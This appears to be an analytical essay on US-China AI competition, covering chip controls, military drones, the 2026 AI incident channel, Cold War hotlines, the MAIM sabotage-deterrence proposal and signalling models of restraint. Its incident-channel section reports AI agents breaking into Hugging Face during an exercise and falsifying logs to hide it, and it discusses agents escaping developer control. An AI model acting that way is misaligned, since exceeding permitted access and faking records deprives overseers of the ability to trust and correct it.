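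Divisions inside the American government make the signal harder to read. The Commerce Department announced the latest restrictions on 16 November 2026, and they took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. They require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt companies with headquarters in the United States. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained a week earlier that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing attribute the new curbs to splits in the administration. If those officials are right, the timing is weak evidence of American intentions, though a Chinese official could have taken it as a deliberate show of strength.

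In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. Because China suspended the ban in return for American restraint, the ban works more like a deterrent threat than the chip controls do. It doesn't show whether China plans to coerce its neighbours, since a government would want that leverage with or without such plans.

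Cutting off something a rival needs can push it to attack while it still can, as the oil embargo did with Japan in 1941. A chip shortage creates less urgency because chips work for years after delivery and China makes its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s while it develops domestic chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. The situation would be more like 1941 if Chinese leaders came to believe that a short delay in AI would leave them permanently at America's mercy. Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and his remark in November that "whoever wins SI wins" encourages that belief.

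### Drones and "intelligentized" warfare

In August 2023 the deputy US defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, later told the *Washington Post* that if China invaded, he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons to delay the invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for a separate Autonomous Warfare Command.

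The United States presents this as deterrence by denial. Short-range drone boats can sink landing ships but cannot occupy a mainland Chinese city. Chinese leaders, however, regard Taiwan as Chinese territory, and they might see the same boats as protection for a government moving towards formal independence, or as a means to blockade Chinese ports.

The range and location of the craft would help show whether they are meant for defence. Short-range craft based on or near Taiwan fit that purpose much better than long-range ones that can reach Chinese missile bases. The software is the hardest part for China to check. Unlike a few thousand boats, software that learns to find mobile nuclear launchers would threaten China's ability to retaliate.

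The Chinese military expects AI to spread through weapons, intelligence and command, and calls the result "intelligentized" warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper said that such warfare was on the horizon. It also accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, and warned that China faced technological surprise and a widening technological gap. These warnings sound fearful, but the same document set the goal of world-class forces by mid-century and refused to rule out using force against Taiwan. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, reports that China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

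Chinese officers have followed American advances closely. *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study by the analyst Elsa Kania, described how they examined the Pentagon's plans to regain its technological edge. It also found that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, impressed them because it suggested that machines might outdo human commanders at strategy. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military use on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for download.

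Copying a rival is weak evidence of fear, since an ambitious army also wants the best methods available. China's choice of projects and their pace would show more about its motives. If China mainly fears an American attack, its projects should concentrate on defending against American drones and protecting its own missiles and command posts, and they should slow down when American programmes do. If it mainly sees an opportunity, they should concentrate on capabilities for an invasion and continue whatever the Pentagon does.

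Speed is ambiguous in the same way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. A state that feared a surprise attack would want this, but so would one that hoped to take Taiwan before American forces arrived. Landing ships are a better clue than software to whether China plans to invade, because it would need them to carry an army across the strait. Even a large landing fleet would not settle China's motive, because its leaders might see a war over Taiwan as recovering their own land, as Egypt's leaders saw their attack in 1973.

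Official statements carry less weight. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of miscalculation, lost trust and escalation. A US military directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. An opportunistic government could have issued either text while giving up very little.

### From the nuclear statement to the incident channel

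In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning anything else, so neither gave up much by agreeing, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. If one starts to automate the decision, though, the other can at least cite the agreement when it objects.

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to launch, but software could mislead leaders much earlier. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A president who acted on such a report would still have kept the promise, because a human would have made the decision.

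The two governments took a broader step on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* (2026). Bessent wanted the talks to produce a shared list of the main dangers, such as agents that nobody can control and hackers who work for no government. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by using websites and writing code.) Trump and Xi confirmed the plan when Xi visited the White House later that week.

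*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the published American and Chinese texts, both of which were short. The governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would take place by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese text. War on the Rocks points out that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like, and therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that makes misunderstanding less likely) rather than arms control.

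Beliefs about who is ahead affect how much such talks can achieve. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump felt able to approve them because he was confident of the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The leader can talk without much risk but sees little need to concede anything, while the follower has reason to wait until it can bargain from a stronger position.

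China's Foreign Ministry also announced on 26 September that the two sides would speed up work on a separate memorandum about military crises. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries' defence departments held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras, who directs China policy at the Pentagon, represented the United States, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented China. They discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon announced no specific agreement, and the article does not mention AI.

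In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the civilian talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences. Three days later, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more cooperation but objected to treating too much technology as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His objection applies to the chip controls, which Bessent regards as compatible with the dialogue.

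### What November produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the role of people in military decisions, but he described the agreement in three different ways. He said that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin unless a person is involved.

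These would have very different effects. The first would seem to require a person for every decision, perhaps including each shot at an incoming missile. Under the third, a general who approved an operation could leave every strike in it to software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the same problem and notes that China's account of the meeting was more cautious. China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA found no mention of the understanding in the written statements from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes.

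Hegseth's new command and the Chinese military's plans can both go ahead under the loosest of these versions, so the understanding is weak evidence of either side's intentions. A written definition that ruled out a system one side was already building would be far more convincing.

It is not clear whether the formal exchange due by November took place, and no outcome is known. VOA had expected the exchange around the time of the Shenzhen summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that the two governments confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the mechanism they use for trade talks. The leaders touched on the same subject in their conversation but settled none of the practical questions about the incident channel.

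### Which incidents would trigger a notice

The September texts do not define "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command should reach the two leaders quickly. The financier Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

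A broad definition could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them, while one limited to severe harm might delay the first notice until after the damage is done. Each notice also gives a rival information about a company's systems and their weaknesses, so governments will be tempted to decide that a doubtful case falls just below the reporting threshold. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

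Triolo says that both countries need rules requiring large AI companies to report incidents to their own governments before the two governments can agree on a threshold for telling each other. The governments would also need technical staff to judge the reports. But a company may not know what its systems have done. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing to report for a week, while the Chinese government would already have been looking for the attacker.

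Even a prompt explanation might not be believed. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. A government could make its explanation more credible by shutting down the agents while the other side watched, handing over their records, or helping repair the damage, because a government that had ordered the attack would be less willing to do these things. These steps might also expose the company's methods, so the two governments have reason to agree beforehand on the least revealing evidence that would still be persuasive.

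### Hotlines, ships and inspections in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text, and operators tested it every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an intervention. The message worked partly because Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and could call them back, whereas the sender of a message about an AI agent may not know what the agent is doing or how to stop it.

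The governments used the hotline again in the war of October 1973, but the United States still put its forces on higher alert around the world when it feared that Soviet troops would go to Egypt. An incident channel would make each government answer for private companies, much as the superpowers had to answer for their allies in both wars. A government that cannot make its own company switch off an agent can offer only partial assurance.

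The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a narrower problem. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been shadowing and harassing one another, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement set rules for manoeuvring and signalling when they met, and the two navies reviewed incidents every year. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the reviews continued through most of the tension of the early 1980s. Naval officers on both sides had a practical interest in avoiding collisions, and both crews could see what had happened.

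AI incidents lack that shared view unless they involve drones or ships. Rules also don't guarantee restraint. The American and Chinese militaries signed understandings on safe encounters in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Chinese officials have long argued that the real problem is American surveillance near their coast, and that rules making it safer would only encourage it.

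In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that exchange notices about missile launches and other activities. These offices may be the best model for AI because they are in use every day and nobody has to decide during a crisis whether sending a message would look weak. In 2013 the American and Russian governments extended the link between them to cover computer incidents. According to War on the Rocks, President Barack Obama used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning reached Moscow, but much of the interference had already happened, and a working channel does not by itself give a state a reason to stop.

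The Vienna Document, a set of European agreements on sharing military information, depends on each party's willingness to explain its actions. Ukraine invoked it in February 2022 and asked Russia to explain the troops gathering near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. In 2023 it stopped sharing information about its forces. The document did not prevent the war, but Russia's refusal to explain such a large concentration of troops was itself a warning. Silence about an AI incident would be harder to interpret, because the government might not know what had happened.

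Fearful and opportunistic states both want to avoid an unintended war, so both have reason to set up a hotline. A hotline can therefore be useful even when neither side knows the other's motive. For the same reason, agreeing to one is poor evidence of peaceful intentions.

### Measures for military AI, and China's suspensions

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2021 CNAS report on AI and stability, proposed measures that would deal with weapons more directly than the incident channel does:

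- Governments could explain how they test military AI and work towards common standards, so that each has less reason to fear that the other is cutting corners.
- An agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the one of 1972, could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet other forces.
- States could keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas.
- Nuclear powers could promise strict human control over launch decisions and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles.

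The 2024 statement adopted part of the last proposal. A wider agreement to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles would be harder to reach, because Russia has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Rules for encounters look more achievable, since each side could watch how the other's drones behaved and complain about specific violations. They would also make it easier to tell whether a drone had malfunctioned or was following orders, because one that broke a published rule would stand out.

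Excluding autonomous weapons from an area would reveal more about a state's intentions than any of the other measures, because a state planning a surprise attack would be reluctant to keep its drones away from the target. It would also be the hardest measure for the United States to accept, because the obvious area is the Taiwan Strait, where Paparo wants to use drones to stop an invasion. Removing them would reassure China if it fears an attack, but would make an invasion easier if China is looking for a chance to launch one. A ban on drones close to either country's mainland coast would weaken Taiwan's defence less, though the strait is so narrow that it might be hard to separate the waters near China's coast from those where the drones would be needed.

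China has repeatedly cut military contacts when tension rose, which is when crisis channels matter most. In August 2022 it suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore the hotline, but its later use was limited, according to UA.News. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

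Beijing uses these suspensions as punishment, but they may also deter. If American commanders cannot count on an explanation during a crisis, they may keep their ships further away. On that logic, a dependable hotline would make American operations near China safer and therefore more frequent. This is a strong objection to relying on rules for military encounters. The objection is weaker for an AI agent that has escaped its developers, because China gains nothing if Washington is unsure who is attacking an American hospital.

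The AI dialogue depends on the officials who run the trade talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and China responds to the new chip controls, the incident channel could be suspended before anyone has used it. The two governments could make a suspension less likely by letting technical staff run the channel and send routine notices and test messages without asking permission each time.

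## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence

If the United States or China came close to building superintelligence, the other could threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will not let a rival take an unbeatable lead, and advise on how to keep them from going to war over it.

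### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superintelligence could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to impose its will on rivals and keep that power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, and that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use it peacefully. If the developer lost control of the system, every other country, including allies, would be in danger too. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or go wrong.

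Under this proposal, a state watches its rival's superintelligence project and warns the rival government. If the warning fails, the state sabotages the project, starting with covert operations that spoil the training of a model and going as far as physical damage to data centres if necessary. Each step shows that the state is willing to take the next. A government that foresees this should conclude that a dash for superintelligence would probably fail. Since each side can sabotage the other's project, neither should try. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China would be likely to notice and try to stop.

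The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The two schemes work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | An attack | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Disables the project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's society | Each side's AI projects |

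MAIM is thus mainly deterrence by denial, but the denial comes from striking first. Michael Mazarr, who led RAND's study of 39 deterrence cases, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear comparison is only a teaching aid, and that American pre-emption against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. That precedent is awkward because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States ended up attacking the programme instead of deterring it.

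For the threat to deter, several things have to be true at once:

- Each state can see how far the other has got.
- Both know roughly what would provoke sabotage.
- The projects stay vulnerable to it.
- Limited sabotage does not grow into a war.
- A state that stops expects its rival to leave it alone and to stop too.

The last condition combines coercive assurance with reassurance to a rival about a government's own project. The second is harder to promise because the government would have to give something up.

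### Seeing a project and reaching it

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that tracking a rival state's progress would be harder than the proposal assumes. He worries that a sudden jump in capability could catch a government off guard. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better training method. A government that cannot see such advances may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

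Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race for superintelligence. They propose more transparency, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. They expect governments to accept such measures only once a threat gives them a reason to. They may be right about motives, but this leaves a difficult early period in which the threats would be in force without the inspections.

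Critics also doubt that sabotage would succeed. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues wrote in 2025 that, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, the supply chain for chips is fragile, and fixing these weaknesses would slow a company down while its competitors pressed ahead.

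Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different tasks. Destroying a country's AI industry would take a war, while delaying its leading project by some months might take much less. But the saboteur would have to repeat the attacks as the target learned to protect itself.

The United States and China may not be equally exposed to attack. In a chapter on preventive attack in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND says he thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively, and he describes China's as more centrally controlled. Deliberately keeping American projects vulnerable to reassure China would be difficult physically, and also politically because private companies own most of them.

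Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people and be less likely to start a war. Mueller mentions the opposite measure, placing likely targets near civilians, as a way to make a threat of retaliation more believable. Where a government builds its data centres would therefore be some evidence of whether it had accepted MAIM.

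### Red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja propose one main red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. They distinguish this from present research, in which AI assists people. Although the distinction is clear in principle, a company could hand nearly all the work to AI and keep a few people to approve each stage, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell whether those people were deciding anything.

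Timing is another difficulty. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if needed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with an older one. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, with members willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Enforcement of this sort assumes that others can detect when a project reaches a certain level of progress, and that stopping it there prevents what would follow. If the last safe moment to intervene comes before anything looks alarming, the state making the threat has to act on very little evidence.

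Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Mueller notes that an exact line invites an opponent to do everything short of crossing it. But a blackout is obvious, and everyone agrees that causing one is hostile. Training a model is ordinary business up to some disputed point, so a vague threat against it covers much of what a rival does every day.

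Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talking fails, a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. They also argue in the same essay that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who attacked. These two claims are hard to reconcile. Repeated unexplained failures may well delay a project, but its owner can't take them as a warning from Beijing or Washington without knowing who caused them, and it might blame the wrong country. Attribution can also be slow, as when OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

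### When stopping costs as much as being stopped

Critics at RAND make a simpler objection. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives the state no reason not to try.

As an invented example, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to an opportunistic state, the attempt uses resources worth 10, and stopping leaves the state at 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and only ends the project, racing is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10, so the state races unless it thinks sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If successful sabotage also does damage worth 40, through lost data centres and a crisis with the state's rival, racing is worth 90 − 140*q*, and the threshold drops to about 64 percent. The threat therefore deters much better if it includes some punishment, but punishment also makes retaliation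 likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that even if the threat did not stop a determined state, it would slow the state down, make it spend money on protection, and push it towards less risky methods. If the state hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

That last inference is doubtful. A frightened government would protect its laboratories for the same reason as an ambitious one, so protection reveals little about motive. American experts already recommend it on defensive grounds. More than 20 leaders and specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of AI assets as their most important priority. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but strategists at RAND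 give similar advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead. If Washington followed this advice, a Chinese official applying Hendrycks and Khoja's test would have to call the United States belligerent.

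### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Critics of MAIM fear that it would cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Mazarr and his colleagues predicted that governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race, not from their proposal. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. In their view, agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would make an existing danger easier to manage.

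Their reply depends on governments already being close to attacking. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether they are. It applies the factors that push states towards preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Much depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI sums up the study's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that this creates a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because an accurate warning about how powerful AI may become could itself raise the risk of an attack.

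According to Mueller, AI would lead to an attack only if it made some government want to attack and that government then decided that attacking was worth the risk. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should fail more often over AI than over other disputes, unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. Large attacks between great powers are the easiest to deter because their harmful consequences are obvious. Small, deniable attacks, such as the early steps of MAIM, are harder to deter because an attacker that expects to stay hidden doesn't fear retaliation. These attacks can also escalate into larger conflicts.

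China may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy them, and try to make better use of the technology. Under that strategy, sabotage would be counterproductive and espionage far more useful. In 2025 he and others published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on six ways AI could cause the next big war "and Why It Probably Won't". These judgements concern a situation with no close precedent, so nobody can check them against past cases as Huth and Russett could with ordinary crises.

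Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI, because states would misjudge each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous in itself because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety.

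### Can AI give a decisive advantage?

A country has much less reason to strike a rival that cannot get far ahead in AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get so far ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough once AI does the research, because the leader's progress would speed up and leave the follower behind.

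In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that even if one state got AGI first and became far richer and better armed, it still could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. It would have to destroy nearly all of the country's weapons at once, or intercept nearly all of those that survived, and it could never rehearse either in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its command systems off networks, and find other ways to deliver a warhead. New weapons, however clever the design, also take time to engineer, manufacture and put into the hands of trained forces. Fearon writes that a superb arms industry would not give a state much power to coerce even North Korea.

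Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, strong in some fields and weak in others, so that no single moment offers anyone total control. AI may also help the weaker side hide. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that American forces use AI for several purposes, including mass and deception. Better deception would make an enemy's missiles harder to find.

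Hendrycks and Khoja think that sole control of superintelligence might undo nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test this, and a much more intelligent system might find a way round the options a defender can list. Still, the obstacles Fearon lists are specific, while the claim that AI will overcome them rests mostly on assumptions about how capable the AI will be.

He concedes that AI could improve missile defence or targeting enough to cause more nuclear arms racing. His argument also does not cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which is one of the two reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for sabotage. And as Mueller stresses, a government may attack because it believes its deterrent is about to fail, even if the belief is wrong.

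### The threat as each kind of rival sees it

The earlier example can be extended to a fearful state, which would gain only safety from having superintelligence but would lose 100 if its rival built one. If the state stops, whether voluntarily or because of sabotage, it expects its rival to build one with probability *r*. Stopping is then worth −100*r*, and racing is worth −10 − *q*(40 + 100*r*).

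| Chance that sabotage succeeds (*q*) | Opportunist | Fearful state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Races | Races if *r* is above 0.10 |
| 0.3 | Races | Races if *r* is above 0.31 |
| 0.5 | Races | Races if *r* is above 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Stops | Stops |

A very reliable threat of sabotage stops both the opportunistic state and the fearful one. If the threat has only an even chance of working, the opportunistic state races whatever its rival promises, while the fearful state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the fearful state puts *r*, the chance that its rival will race, at 0.4 and is ready to stop. If the rival threatens it while continuing its own project, the threat looks like an attempt to eliminate a competitor. The fearful state may then raise its estimate to 0.7, and at that level it races.

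The table leaves out some choices. A fearful state could hide or harden its project, which lowers *q*, or it could strike first at the forces that threaten it. An opportunist could pretend to stop. MAIM is therefore most promising against an opportunist whose project is easy to see and hard to protect. Against a fearful state, MAIM needs limits that also bind the threatening side, which Hendrycks and Khoja partly recognise by calling for mutual inspections.

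### What governments have done

In Washington, the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre, urges policymakers to adopt the strategy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a paper by two researchers at an American national laboratory who speak only for themselves, calls MAIM a prominent example of arms control for military AI. The label is odd because the paper defines arms control as a diplomatic framework, while the minimal version of MAIM needs no agreement.

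Mazarr finds that neither government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese officials see the contest as gradual, do not expect a sudden defeat, and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

The agreement of September 2026 fits his reading, because it left both countries free to develop whatever they like. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" is closer to the belief that would provoke sabotage, according to MAIM's designers, but his government kept preparing talks with China.

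Public conduct is weak evidence about covert plans. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, even when little is at stake, so both countries may already have some of the means to do this. But secret preparations cannot deter anyone, so a government adopting MAIM would have to tell its rival that it was ready to attack AI projects, and roughly what would make it do so.

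## Demonstrated restraint, a proposal for reassurance

MAIM relies on sabotage to keep any country from getting far ahead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell of GovAI and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consider what the United States could do if it got far ahead anyway. They fear that a rival expecting to be at America's mercy might start a preventive war, even at some risk of nuclear war. To avoid this, the United States would have to convince its rivals that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling".

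*Restraint* here means that the United States would still acquire the capability but commit itself not to trample anyone with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one use that rivals might fear: the leader could shut down every other AI programme by threats or force, which would make its dominance permanent.

Patell and Guest argue that such a commitment would benefit the United States too, although some Americans would see it as a gift to an adversary. They reason that a war with a major power would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it won. They also expect rivals to hold the government responsible for what American companies build. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although a private firm had made it.

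### The order of play

The paper's appendices model the problem as a game between a leading state and its rival:

1. Chance makes the leading state either restrained or aggressive. The rival knows the odds, but only the leader knows the result.
2. The leader chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
4. If the rival waited, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

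An aggressive leader in the arms race is an opportunistic state, and its rival is a fearful one. Suppose exploiting the lead is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A preventive war gives each side a payoff of −50, being exploited gives the rival −200, and peace gives both sides 0. The rival attacks if it thinks it has more than a one-in-four chance of being exploited, because at one in four its expected loss (0.25 × 200 = 50) equals its loss from war.

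Patell and Guest see two central difficulties. The gains from a decisive advantage may far exceed any cost a state can pay today, and a sum that looks huge now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Yoder's doubts about the good behaviour of rising states also apply, with much more at stake.

The other difficulty is that intentions may change. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who stay in office may want more once they can get it. No official has ever held this much power, so a rival may assume the worst.

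### Which signals work

An aggressive leader would accept a sunk cost of 30 to avoid the war, because it would then exploit its lead and gain 70 overall instead of losing 50. A restrained leader would accept the same cost, so the rival could not infer from this which kind of leader it faces.

Requiring a larger sacrifice doesn't help. A restrained leader will give up as much as 50 to avoid losing 50 in a war, but an aggressive one will give up as much as 150 because it gains the chance to dominate as well as peace. Any sacrifice large enough to discourage the aggressive leader would discourage the restrained one first. In Kydd's game, an opportunist had to pass up a chance to exploit its rival to fake restraint. Here the leader has no such chance until its lead arrives, so an aggressive leader gives up no more by faking restraint than a restrained one does by showing it.

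Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whatever it does with its advantage.

Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize exploitation itself. Patell and Guest adapt the reducible cost into something like a bond, which a state deposits in advance and gets back only if it shows restraint. The table gives the aggressive leader's payoffs if the rival waits.

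| Signal | If it holds back | If it exploits its lead | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 30 | −30 | 70 | Exploits |
| Installment cost of 30 | −30 | 70 | Exploits |
| Public promise that costs 30 to break | 0 | 70 | Exploits |
| Bond of 80 | 0 | 20 | Exploits |
| Bond of 110 | 0 | −10 | Holds back |

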